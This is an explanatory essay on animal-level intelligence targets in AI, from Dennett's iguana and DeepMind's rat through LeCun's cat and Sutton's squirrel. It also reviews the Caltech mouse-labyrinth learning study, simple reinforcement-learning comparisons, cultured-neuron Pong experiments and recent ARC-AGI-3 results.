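The scaling argument is also in some tension with Zador's doubts about scaling. In a lecture at Stony Brook University, according to SBU News' *Mind Brain Lecture*, he compared larger AI models to better aeroplanes, which will never fly to the moon however much they improve. Supporters of the artificial mouse must therefore believe that enlarging the present design will fail while enlarging the mouse's design will work. Both can be true if the mouse has the right design. Adam Marblestone, one of the 27 co-authors, described on the Dwarkesh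 Podcast what part of that design might be. A language model natively predicts the next token from the ones before it. He suggested that any area of cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, so that it could fill the gap in "the quick brown fox blank blank the lazy dog" as readily as continue the sentence. Nobody has yet shown that enlarging such a system would produce a human-level mind.

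The embodied Turing test would not settle the matter either, because it measures only behaviour. A virtual mouse could pass using methods that no brain uses, and the similarity between mouse and human brains would then give no reason to expect much from a larger version. The scaling argument requires the artificial mouse to work the way a real mouse does. The stricter test that also compares internal activity comes closer to checking this, but two systems with similar activity can still respond differently to being scaled up.

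Proponents now ask for less than they did in 2019, when they proposed the mouse as AI's next goal. In a 2026 paper written after a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers in August 2025, Zador, Fellous and colleagues accept that scaling current systems may well continue to bring gains. They describe their programme as a complement to industry's. It would have new designs ready whether the current approach stalls in three years or in fifteen. Pursuing a second approach in case the first stalls is much easier to defend than claiming to know the best one. Their examples are also less tied to the mouse. Zador's list of things no machine could do began with building a nest, while the 2026 paper describes a robot that can't make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, a task that is also beyond a mouse.

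## Animal-level targets set by AI researchers

The idea of building a whole animal before a human mind predates Zador's version. In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett published a short commentary called *Why not the whole iguana?* AI researchers at the time wrote programs for single human abilities, such as playing chess or understanding stories. Dennett thought this could lead them to tricks that would be useless in a complete mind, which has to see, move, remember and choose at the same time. He suggested modeling a whole creature with a simple life instead. The creature could be imaginary, such as a three-wheeled iguana from Mars, provided someone also designed a habitat for it to cope with.

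The roboticist Rodney Brooks built creatures in this spirit at MIT from the mid-1980s. His robots ran simple control programs in layers, with no central model of the world. One layer avoided obstacles, another made the robot wander, and a higher one could take over when the robot had somewhere to go. Genghis walked over rough ground on six legs, and Herbert collected empty drinks cans from offices. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued, much as Zador later did, that moving and sensing took far longer to evolve than reasoning, so reasoning should be fairly simple once the rest works. He recommended adding abilities gradually, with a complete working creature at every stage. In 1993, however, his group went from insect-like robots straight to Cog, which had a humanlike head, arms and torso, without first building robots modelled on reptiles or small mammals.

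Stewart Wilson called artificial animals "animats". His first, described in 1985, lived on a computer grid among trees and food, sensed only the squares next to it, and learned from reward which way to step. In *The Animat Path to AI* (1991), he proposed making the environment harder in stages and adding mechanisms to the animat only when it could no longer cope. In the easiest environments, the animat can choose the right step from what it currently senses, but it needs memory in harder ones, where two places can look alike.

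Wilson's approach gave researchers a task, finding food, and a measure, the number of steps an animat took to reach it. But he ranked environments rather than species, so researchers could not use his ranking to tell when an animat had become as capable as a frog. He also set no dates, whereas Moravec used computing power to work out dates for particular animals.

### DeepMind and the rat

The best-known animal target of the deep learning period came from DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. Hassabis (2016), its co-founder and chief executive, announced the target in an Oxford lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future*, on 24 February 2016. He first showed a program that had learned to play many Atari video games. Its input was about 30,000 numbers per frame, one for each point on the screen, and its only instruction was to raise the score. In *Breakout*, where the player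 bounces a ball to knock down a wall, the program missed the ball most of the time after 100 games and played about as well as a person after 300. After another 200, it had learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall, a strategy its programmers hadn't known.

Hassabis then showed a similar program in three-dimensional mazes, where it collected green apples and looked for an exit marked by a floating red object. He said a rat might be able to do this, and that DeepMind would next try to build "a kind of rat level intelligence".

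The choice of a rat as the target suited DeepMind's methods. Hassabis believed that a thinking machine had to be grounded in a rich stream of sensation and action, but he preferred to get that stream from games rather than robots. A game provides unlimited practice, thousands of agents can play at once, and the score shows whether a change to the program has helped. He also used evidence from the brain to decide which ideas deserved years of work. Dopamine neurons appear to carry out a form of reinforcement learning, which gave him confidence that this method belonged in a general AI. His doctoral research was on memory and imagination in the human hippocampus, the same structure that contains place cells in rats.

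He was more ambitious in a talk that spring at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre based at MIT. According to 33rd Square's *Demis Hassabis Looks Towards General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he said that one of DeepMind's goals "over this next year" was to "[kind of]" create a rat-level AI, which he described as an agent that could do "all of the things a rat can do". This target was broader than the mazes and apples he had mentioned at Oxford, and it now had a rough deadline.

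The target still had no measure, even though he had told the Oxford audience that a company with a distant goal especially needs short-term waypoints to check its direction. He had also said that a whole team at DeepMind worked on benchmarks, and warned that researchers who design their own tests may unconsciously choose ones that suit their algorithms. A list of rat behaviours from an outside laboratory would have met both concerns, but he didn't offer one in either talk.

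The forum post *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI* argued that Hassabis was not prone to overly bold predictions, so a real rat-level AI might arrive within a couple of years. If it did, according to the post, people should expect human-level AI much sooner than they had. In its view, going that quickly from below the level of a worm to that of a puzzle-solving mammal would be a form of proof that general intelligence needs no mysterious missing ingredient.

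One reader replied that Atari and Go can be simulated perfectly, so DeepMind could generate as much training data as it liked, while most real problems come with little data. Another answered that the internet holds billions of hours of video, trillions of images and huge amounts of text, and that networks could learn from these without labels. The second reader came close to predicting how the field would advance, although the programs that later learned from text were very different from rats.

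DeepMind continued to work with mazes for a while. In December 2016 it publicly released DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments for training agents, built on the engine of the video game *Quake III Arena*. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to keep track of its position from its own speed and direction. Some of its units became active in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor, as grid cells in a rat's brain do. An agent that used this network took shortcuts when doors opened in a maze, which was a step toward a rat's ability to navigate.

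Most of DeepMind's famous work pursued other goals. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, its successor AlphaZero learned the game with no human examples, AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, and the company's main general system became Gemini, a family of large language models. DeepMind still drew ideas from neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis and colleagues (2017) argued that so few of the many possible designs for a general AI would work that researchers should study the human brain, the only working example they have. They also wanted to study animal cognition for what it could reveal about higher abilities. Their argument supports learning from animals such as rats, but it doesn't require building an AI with a rat's intelligence.

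DeepMind doesn't appear ever to have announced that it had reached rat level or that it had given up. The words "kind of" in the target allow both a literal and a looser reading. DeepMind missed the target in the literal sense. By the spring of 2017 it had agents that could find their way around a maze by sight, but none with whiskers, a sense of smell or paws, let alone one that could do everything a rat does with them. If "rat-level" meant remembering where things are in a maze, DeepMind could argue that it succeeded within a year or two.

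At Oxford, Hassabis said that human-level AI was decades away. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes a later interview in which he said AGI was "probably three to five years away". Nobody had built the rat-level AI that the forum post expected to justify such a change, so for Hassabis at least, it was not a milestone that had to come first.

### Cats as a measure of what is missing

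At a conference in 2024, Hassabis compared AI with a cat instead, telling the former British prime minister Tony Blair that AI was "still not even at cat intelligence yet, as a general system". Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat*, although Hassabis had said that AI had not reached that level. The qualification "as a general system" matters because he also said that AI already played games better than the best people in the world. In his description, AI's abilities were uneven, so a system could be far ahead of any cat at Go but behind it in other areas. He said that planning, memory, tool use and asking good questions still needed work.

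This comment described the present and set no target. Hassabis says his benchmark for AGI has always been the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. He asks whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, or invented Go rather than just played it. No cat could do either, so a machine might match a cat in every respect without getting any closer to his benchmark.

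Yann LeCun has more often used the cat, as a more demanding target. In a post of 5 February 2023, which Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces, he wrote that "we will have to reach Cat-Level & Dog-Level AI" before human-level AI, and that the field was nowhere near doing so. MIT News lists an earlier MSNBC item with the line "A rat is smarter than Google", which it credits to LeCun and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum.

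Zador recommends animal-level intelligence as the best route to general AI, while LeCun's 2023 post makes the stronger claim that nobody can skip that stage. A machine that was plainly human-level but understood the physical world less well than a cat would prove LeCun wrong. However, he could reply that no machine should be called human-level until it has that understanding. His claim would then be true by definition.

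Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and do some reasoning, all "much better than the biggest LLMs" (*Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*, 2024). He used the comparison to argue that fears of dangerous AI were largely imaginary. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the most advanced AI systems had none of the capacities he listed for a cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. These were a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning.

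This list comes closer to a measure than anything else in the cat comparisons, but some parts have held up better than others. The claim about reasoning has held up worst, because a system that proves new theorems is reasoning by any ordinary standard, and a cat does nothing comparable. Planning is harder to judge. An AI agent has to plan when it writes and tests a large program, but it doesn't have to plan a jump onto a moving curtain. The comparison of memory depends on what counts as memory. Language models can keep notes in files and consult them later, while a cat's experience changes the cat itself. LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up best, since robots still struggle in unfamiliar rooms.

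So he was probably right that cats had something important that language models lacked, and wrong to say that the models had none of the four. As the linguistics blog Language Log pointed out, "smart" can refer to many different abilities, including some that cats lack, such as summarising the news. The comparison is also weak evidence that AI is harmless, because a system can be worse than a cat at judging a leap and still be very good at breaking into computers.

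### From the cat to a company

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company, now called Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). He said it would build systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, can reason, and can plan complex sequences of actions. He had credited cats with the same four abilities in almost the same words, though the announcement did not mention cats.

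The programme relies on world models, networks that predict what will happen next in the physical world, including the effects of the system's own actions. LeCun wants them to predict a compressed description of the future and ignore unpredictable detail. If someone throws a ball toward a tree, the model should predict where the ball will go, but predicting how every leaf will move would waste computation.

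His colleagues at Meta had already demonstrated the approach on a small scale. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could then plan how to pick up objects and put them down in laboratories it had never seen, although its performance depended on the camera's position. The result was promising for learning about the physical world by watching, but it covered only a few short tasks with an arm fixed to a table, far short of a cat's ability to move around a kitchen.

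AMI's announcement gave no test for any of the four abilities and no date for reaching them, and LeCun does not appear to have claimed cat-level ability for any system since. To build a fair test from his list, researchers could hide food in an unfamiliar house, let the machine explore for an hour, bring it back a week later with the furniture moved, and compare how quickly it and a cat find the food. Without an agreed test of this kind, no one will be able to say whether AMI has reached cat-level ability, even if it makes a great deal of progress.

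### Sutton's squirrel and Karpathy's ghosts

Richard Sutton made his remark about the squirrel to Patel in September 2025, while they were disagreeing about what AI should copy. Patel had brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that people depend on skills no individual could work out alone. Arctic seal hunters, for example, imitate their elders to learn how to find the seal, make the bait and prepare the meat safely. Patel wanted to know what lets humans, unlike any other animal, reach the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton asked why he was trying to distinguish humans at all. He accepted Henrich's account but thought imitation was a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals. He called language "just a small veneer on the surface", the same image Moravec had used for reasoning.

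Sutton chose a squirrel because of how it learns. "Squirrels don't go to school," he said, yet they learn all about their world. He describes life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and intelligence as changing the actions to get more reward. The animal's knowledge is also about this stream, such as what will follow if it jumps from a branch, so it can check that knowledge against what happens and keep learning throughout its life. Sutton thinks a machine should learn this way from the start.

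Sutton's squirrel is a less definite target than DeepMind's rat. He named no task or date, and "understood" is ambiguous. A neuroscientist might want to trace every circuit involved in burying a nut, while an engineer might accept a robot that buries nuts and finds them again in winter. The embodied Turing test at least specifies what an artificial squirrel would have to do.

Andrej Karpathy replied within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), where he shortened Sutton's remark to "If we understood a squirrel, we'd be almost done". The short version sounds like a claim about finishing AI, but Sutton had spoken only of understanding human intelligence. Karpathy's main objection applies to either version. He asks whether any single algorithm could learn everything from experience alone, as Sutton hopes, and considers the two examples usually offered as proof. The first is AlphaZero, which learned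 Go from scratch, but Karpathy regards Go as a closed and simple world, a harder version of tic-tac-toe. The second is animals, but he doubts that they learn from scratch.

Karpathy's example is a baby zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. An untrained reinforcement learning program begins by acting at random, and a zebra that twitched its muscles at random would not be able to run. Karpathy attributes much of what looks like learning in animals to the brain maturing.

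This is almost exactly Zador's argument about the colt, but Zador wants engineers to look for better wiring rules, while Karpathy settles for pretraining. Karpathy calls the result a ghost, a different kind of mind that starts as an imitation of what people have written and has never had a body or a childhood. He thinks engineers might gradually make ghosts more like animals, perhaps by adding curiosity or play. Or the two might stay as different as planes and birds, and ghosts could still change the world. He put double-digit percentage uncertainty on his views and encouraged the people who disagreed.

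Sutton can answer the zebra example, because his approach allows a learner to have prior knowledge that it can check against the world. The example is evidence against learning everything from nothing, but much weaker evidence against learning continually from experience, which Sutton cares about most. Patel raised another difficulty when he interviewed Karpathy that October. He said that evolution seems to pass on a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, because a model picks up facts and also develops internal circuits for learning from the context it is given. He would like to remove many of the facts and keep this "cognitive core", which would make the result of pretraining considerably more like a genome.

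Karpathy also doubted the animal approach because he had worked at OpenAI when it was following a similar one. In *Andrej Karpathy*, he told Patel that the years researchers spent on Atari and other games were "a misstep". His own project tried to train an agent to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent hit keys and clicked more or less at random, hardly ever earned a reward, and so learned almost nothing. Today's computer-using agents, which developers build on top of language models, work much better, and Karpathy concludes that the language model has to come first.

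That is good evidence about the order that worked for software, but weaker evidence about bodies, because a web page is made of text that people wrote for other people and a forest is not. A machine that started with a squirrel's innate abilities might also have received enough reward to learn from, but nobody has tried that.

Karpathy's own target for AI agents is easier to check than any of the animal-level targets. In the October interview, he said that an agent should be like an employee or intern one would hire, and that agents at the time weren't good enough. He guessed that fixing this would take about a decade. An employer can give an intern and an agent the same work, compare the results, and repeat the comparison every year until 2035.

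## Learning a maze from about ten rewards

Sutton said that squirrels learn all about their world without going to school, but he didn't say how quickly. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues at Caltech measured how quickly mice learn in a similar way. They joined an ordinary cage to a dark maze by a short tunnel, opened the tunnel in the evening and left. A camera under the floor recorded the next seven hours. Nobody trained the mice or corrected their wrong turns. Thirsty mice still learned a route through six junctions to a hidden water port after about ten drinks.

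The maze's entrance corridor ends in a T-junction, and each arm leads to another junction. Six levels of branching give 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. All the junctions on a level have the same shape, so a mouse can't tell from the layout which one it has reached. One dead end had a port that gave a drop of water when a mouse poked it, then shut off for 90 seconds. Ten mice had gone up to a day without water. Another ten had food and water in the cage and got no reward in the maze. One of these hardly entered the maze, which left 19 mice to study.

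All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Their first trips from the entrance to the water could take hundreds of steps, where a step is a move from one junction or dead end to the next. The shortest route takes six steps. With every ten or so rewards, the rate of wrong turns fell to about 37% of what it had been. Late in the night, about three-quarters of the trips were perfect, and some took only two seconds.

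The mice had much more experience than "ten rewards" suggests. They made about 2,000 decisions an hour. Because of the 90-second shutoff, a mouse needed at least 13.5 minutes to collect ten drinks, enough time for about 450 decisions. A reinforcement learning researcher would count each decision as a sample. Even the mice that did not need water spent 44% of the night in the maze.

The mice also explored efficiently. One mouse made 76 visits to dead ends before it had seen half of the maze's 64. A perfect searcher would need 32 visits, and one that turned at random would need about 139. Rosenberg and colleagues reproduced most of this skill with four numbers describing the mice's turning habits, such as carrying on through a junction rather than turning back, and alternating left and right turns. A simulated mouse with these habits, which remembered only its last move, searched about 87%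 as efficiently as the real ones. All 19 mice had nearly the same habits, so the team suspects that they may be innate. Karpathy's web-browsing agent started with no such habits.

### Counting the route in bits

Rosenberg and colleagues measure the difficulty of a task in bits. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among three is log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. At each of the six junctions on the way to the water, the mouse can take either of two corridors ahead or go back. The whole route therefore comes to

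6 × log₂3 ≈ 9.5 bits

which the team rounds to a "10-bit" choice. It is like picking one sequence of turns out of 3⁶ = 729.

They compare this with a standard laboratory task in which a light appears on one side and the mouse has to turn a small steering wheel the other way. Mice take weeks to learn this one-bit choice, and even then their scores typically get only two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

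| | Labyrinth | Steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Information learned | About 10 bits | At most 1 bit |
| Rewards needed | About 10 | About 5,000 |
| Time needed | About an hour | 3 to 6 weeks |

The mice in the maze learned about 5,000 times as fast per reward. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that they learned 6,000 times as fast per unit of time. Their summary gives a more cautious figure of 1,000.

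Some of this difference comes from the counting method. Mice rarely turn back at a junction, even before they have learned anything about the maze, so they hardly need to learn to avoid that third option. With two options at each junction, the route takes six bits to specify, the same as picking one dead end out of 64. Six bits would still be a lot to learn from ten drinks.

The slow figure of 10,000 trials for steering-wheel training is doubtful too. In the tone experiments in Kuchibhotla's laboratory, mice could know a rule thousands of trials before their scores showed it. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect something similar happens at the steering wheel, because a mouse with a strong drive to explore and only two possible answers can explore only by giving the wrong one. If so, the 10,000 trials reflect the animal's patience as well as its learning. People can make mice look slower than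 machines by citing the steering wheel, or a screen task such as recognising shapes through fog, which also takes rodents long practice, and can make them look faster by citing the labyrinth.

People seem to do no better than mice in this maze. *Mice can learn much faster than previously thought*, a Caltech news release (Dajose, 2021), reports that Rosenberg and Zhang turned the maze into a video game and gave it to graduate students in their laboratory, who learned the way after about as many successes as the mice. The release gives no figures and the published study doesn't mention the game, so this is closer to an anecdote than a result. The students also couldn't feel the walls or sense their own movement. If the finding holds up, mice and people do about equally well in the maze, and we can't learn much from it about how they differ.

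### Sudden insight and the reviewers' doubts

As the night went on, thirsty mice also learned to reach the water from other parts of the maze, sometimes through 11 junctions without a mistake. Rosenberg and colleagues counted these long direct routes and compared them with similar routes to three unrewarded dead ends in matching positions. One mouse found the water port after 75 seconds, and its rate of drinking jumped fivefold at 1,380 seconds. Its long routes to the water stayed as rare as those to the dead ends until 2,070 seconds, when they became five times as frequent. The team calls such a jump a moment of sudden insight, as if the mouse had just understood how the maze fitted together.

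They found jumps like this in five of the ten thirsty mice. Dajose writes that each mouse had a "lightbulb moment", which overstates the finding.

The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' comments and the team's replies alongside *Mice in a labyrinth*. The reviewers didn't trust the statistics behind the insights. In its first draft, the team had compared a sudden step in the reward rate with a smooth curve that rose faster and faster. But a port that shuts off for 90 seconds after each reward can give at most 40 rewards an hour, so the rate has to level off, and the smooth curve would fit badly even if a mouse had learned gradually. The team switched to an S-shaped curve whose steepness could be fitted to the data. Six mice still showed a rapid change, and the team dropped one of them because the time of its jump was uncertain by about 900 seconds.

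The objection therefore does not disprove the jumps, but they show only that behaviour changed quickly, and "insight" is a guess about the cause. Rosenberg and colleagues add that such jumps challenge conventional reinforcement learning, in which each reward changes the learner's behaviour by a tiny amount. This is true of algorithms set to learn in tiny steps, but an algorithm that takes large steps can also change its behaviour abruptly.

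The reviewers worried even more about smell. A mouse might lay a scent trail and follow it instead of remembering the route. The team tested this by turning the maze through 180 degrees after at least six hours, when four mice already knew the way. For two of them, the team turned only the floor. A mouse following marks on the floor would end up at the dead end opposite the port. Three of the four went straight to the port, and the fourth made one visit to the wrong place first. The change disturbed them a little, with visits to the wrong place rising by a factor of 1.8 and rewards falling by about 30%. So experienced mice don't depend on scent marks, but the test can't show whether they used them while learning.

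Later work from the same laboratory makes it less likely that the mice followed a scent trail. Rosenberg's doctoral thesis, *Innate Navigation* (2022), describes preliminary tests on mice whose smell neurons a colleague had destroyed with zinc sulfate. These mice did slightly worse at first but learned direct routes to the water, and some showed the same sudden jumps.

The third doubt concerned the way home. Rosenberg and colleagues report that most mice, on their first trip into the maze, came straight back to the exit from a dead end. This takes six correct choices in a row, which the researchers call unlikely by chance. The way back usually differed from the way in. The researchers concluded that a mouse learns the way home in a single trip.

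The reviewers suggested that a mouse could produce much the same pattern without knowing the way home if it kept going until it reached a dead end and tended to avoid its own fresh scent. The team answered that the real mice often went back over fresh ground while other parts of the maze were still untouched, which rules out the scent part. The dead-end part is harder to answer, because if mice turn round almost only at dead ends, the last direct stretch of nearly every trip has to start at one. A mouse that chose evenly between the two ways forward at each junction would get straight out from about one dead end in 64, and more often if, like these mice, it slightly preferred the turning that leads outward. The mice visited many dead ends on their first long trips. The team could test whether the mice know the way home by checking whether they leave sooner than simulated mice with the same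 turning habits.

### A simple algorithm in the same maze

Is learning a six-junction route from ten rewards beyond a machine? One of the oldest methods in reinforcement learning, one-step Q-learning, gives a useful comparison. The learner keeps a table with a number, Q(s, a), for every place s and every action a it can take there. The number estimates how much reward will follow. Each time the learner acts, it receives a reward r (usually zero), arrives at a new place s′, and changes the entry for what it has just done:

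Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in the table for the new place. The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the entry, and the discount γ makes distant rewards worth less than near ones.

Suppose that α is 1, γ is 0.9, water is worth 1, and every entry starts at zero. Number the junctions on the route from 1, nearest the entrance, to 6, next to the water. On the first successful run, the learner goes from junction 5 to junction 6 while junction 6 is still worth nothing, so the entry for junction 5 stays at zero. Only the turn at junction 6 leads to water, and its entry becomes 1. On the second run, the learner moves from junction 5 to a place that is now worth 1, so the entry for junction 5 becomes 0.9. The value moves back one junction with each run:

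| After rewarded run | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Junction 4 | Junction 5 | Junction 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

After six rewards, the correct turn has the highest number at every junction, and the learner can walk straight to the water. Detours take time but don't increase the number of rewards it needs, because every trip from the entrance passes through all six junctions. If the learner also stores each run and replays it backwards from the water, it can fill in the whole bottom row after one reward.

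A planner with a map also needs only one reward. Once it has learned how the maze connects, it can work out a route to the water from anywhere after finding it once. Rosenberg's thesis describes a model of this kind, called endotaxis, that runs on simulated neurons. As the model explores, its map cells learn which places are next to each other, without any reward. When it first finds water, a goal cell forms connections to the map cells that are active at that moment. The goal cell then responds more strongly the closer the model is to the water, and the model always moves to the neighbouring place where this response is strongest.

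The mathematics behind the map is neat. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever two places are one step apart and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying A by itself k times counts the routes of k steps between any two places. The map cells compute approximately

Y = (1 − γA)⁻¹ = 1 + γA + γ²A² + γ³A³ + …

where γ is now a small number that sets the strength of the connections, and the 1 stands for the identity matrix. Because each extra step multiplies a route's contribution by γ, the shortest route dominates the sum. The distance between two places is then log Y / log γ, rounded up. For three places in a row and γ = 0.1, Y is 0.102 for neighbours and 0.0102 for the two ends. The formula gives 0.99 and 1.99, which round up to the correct distances of 1 and 2.

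Real neurons couldn't use this formula directly in a large maze. Even at the most favourable setting, the signal shrinks about threefold with every step, or about 500,000-fold over the 12 steps of the longest route to the water. A neuron can handle perhaps a 100-fold range. The thesis therefore adds a stage that amplifies weak signals.

Judged by rewards alone, the mice did slightly worse than the simplest Q-learner and much worse than a planner. But the algorithms started with information about location that the mice had to work out for themselves, so this doesn't make the algorithms cleverer than mice. The Q-learner's table already has a row for each of the 63 junctions, and the algorithm always receives its current junction as input. Endotaxis likewise begins with cells that recognise each place.

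### Recognising places in the dark

A mouse in the labyrinth has to work out where it is in the dark, among junctions built to feel the same. It can feel the walls with its whiskers, follow any smells, and sense its own movement. It may be able to navigate largely by sensing its movement. *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice* reports that mice didn't need landmarks to learn which of a hundred holes hid food, and that they could take new shortcuts. In Rosenberg's preliminary tests, mice with trimmed whiskers still found direct routes through the labyrinth, though they could probably feel the walls with their faces.

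Engineers can build much of this into a robot by hand. Since the 1970s they have held Micromouse contests, in which small robots explore an unfamiliar maze, work out a fast route and then race along it. But the rules specify the size of the squares and the position of the goal, and the designers program in what a wall is. DeepMind's agents learned to navigate from images with less such help, but they needed far more practice than the roughly 15,000 moves a mouse makes in a night. Turning raw sensation into a map of the labyrinth is therefore harder than using that map to learn quickly from rewards.

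Mice can do this repeatedly. *Mice in the Manhattan Maze*, a follow-up by Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues in the same laboratory, describes experiments in a reconfigurable maze with 2¹²¹ possible layouts. Inexperienced mice learned nine-turn routes through three layouts in two days, and needed about ten round trips to learn the first. A table of Q-values learned for one layout would not help in the next.

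*Cognition with and without cortex* (Zheng, 2026) tested mutant mice born without a hippocampus and most of the neocortex in the same maze. They took about three times as long as normal mice to find the reward, but then learned a short route to it from a single experience, about as well as normal mice. They remembered the maze for weeks or even months, and solved new layouts more efficiently after learning the first. These results challenge the idea that the neocortex makes the mouse a good model of general intelligence. The source is only a poster abstract from a Caltech neuroscience retreat, so the findings need confirmation in a full paper, but Rosenberg had already seen signs of the same thing in the labyrinth.

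If the result is right, it weakens the link between this kind of learning and the distance claim. Zador attributes much of human intelligence to an elaborated neocortex. A machine that learned mazes as fast as a mouse might only have matched what the older parts of a mouse's brain can do, which would be little evidence of how close it was to a human.

### Cultured neurons and Pong

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) also compared sample efficiency, but used neurons in a dish instead of whole animals. It tested them against three deep reinforcement learning algorithms at a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The neurons came from mouse embryos or human stem cells. In a system called DishBrain, about a million of them grew on a chip that could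 stimulate them and record their activity.

Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells. The choice of electrode indicated its height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated its distance. Activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes gave a short, regular burst. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of random stimulation, followed by a four-second pause. There was no reward in the ordinary sense. The idea was that the cells would reorganise their activity in response to predictable and unpredictable input.

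A culture played about 70 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team gave each algorithm 70 rallies of training. In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture made more hits per rally than any of the algorithms. The cultures also improved significantly between the first five minutes and the rest of the session, while the algorithms mostly did not. To test whether the algorithms were struggling because they had to learn from an image of 1,600 points, the team tried giving them only the positions of the ball and paddle, or only a coarse position for the ball. The overall result didn't change.

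The lead was modest, though. A "long rally" in this study means three or more hits, and on that measure one algorithm, A2C, still beat the human cells in the last 15 minutes when it received only the ball's position. The human cells also did worse than some of the algorithms in the first five minutes, so they had more room for the improvement that the study emphasises.

Seventy rallies is also a very short time for algorithms of this type, which start with random connections and change them in small steps. When the team let them train for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. An earlier version of the study, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that the team searched only some of the possible settings for each algorithm and didn't try model-based methods, which learn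 to predict the game and generally need fewer samples. The team did try a program based on a theory of how brains learn, and it improved faster than the three standard algorithms. Two of the paper's five authors, including the corresponding author, work at Cortical Labs, which developed DishBrain.

The study shows that a small network of living cells can improve at a game within minutes. It didn't compare the cells with the best available software, so it doesn't show that neurons learn faster. It also provides little evidence about mice, because a culture has none of the wiring that a mouse inherits. If Zador is right, that wiring is the main reason animals learn quickly.

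### Learning from little experience in 2026

The three algorithms in the *Pong* study date from 2015 to 2017, and newer reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from much less play. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye and colleagues (2021) had their program EfficientZero play each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of about two hours. Its median score was 109% of a human tester's. DQN, the oldest of the three earlier algorithms, had needed about 500 times as much play to reach a similar level. EfficientZero learns a model of the game, plans with it, and goes over its stored experience many times, so it is closer to the planner with a map than to the one-step Q-learner.

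It also started each game with no earlier training, which no mouse does. Machines with earlier training can learn even faster. The Adaptive Agent Team (2023) at DeepMind, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent on an enormous variety of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent could then work out an unfamiliar task in a few attempts, about as quickly as people. Its connection strengths no longer changed by then, so it learned by keeping a record of what had happened and responding to it.

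Large language models learn new tasks in a similar way within the context window, the text and other input that a model can take into account at once. Lampinen's worked examples had their effect this way. A model can also act, receive the result and try something else, and researchers have tested this with mazes. Pretraining prepares a model to learn this way, much as exploring the labyrinth prepares a mouse for its first drink. But what the model has learned in the window is lost when the window is cleared, unless the model has saved notes, while Zheng's mice remembered their mazes for weeks.

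The best-known test of learning in unfamiliar surroundings is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which follows Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system acquires a skill.

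People can solve all of the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The GPT-6 Astra score was measured on the Standard harness, the software the foundation uses to connect models to the games when comparing companies.

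On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context window. The model was the same in both cases, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the software around it. How well such a system learns evidently depends a good deal on how it manages its memory. The higher score counts only if one treats that software as part of the learner. The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

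These scores undermine the argument that machines need thousands of attempts at anything unfamiliar while animals need only a few. They don't show that a machine has overtaken a mouse, because they are measured against human performance and nobody has a rodent baseline for these games. A mouse would probably score zero, more because of the screens and buttons than because of any limit on its learning. The model also skips the same part of the labyrinth task that the simple algorithms skipped. It receives each scene as a grid of coloured squares, so it never has to work out where it is by feeling its way along a wall in the dark.

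## Seeing under poor conditions

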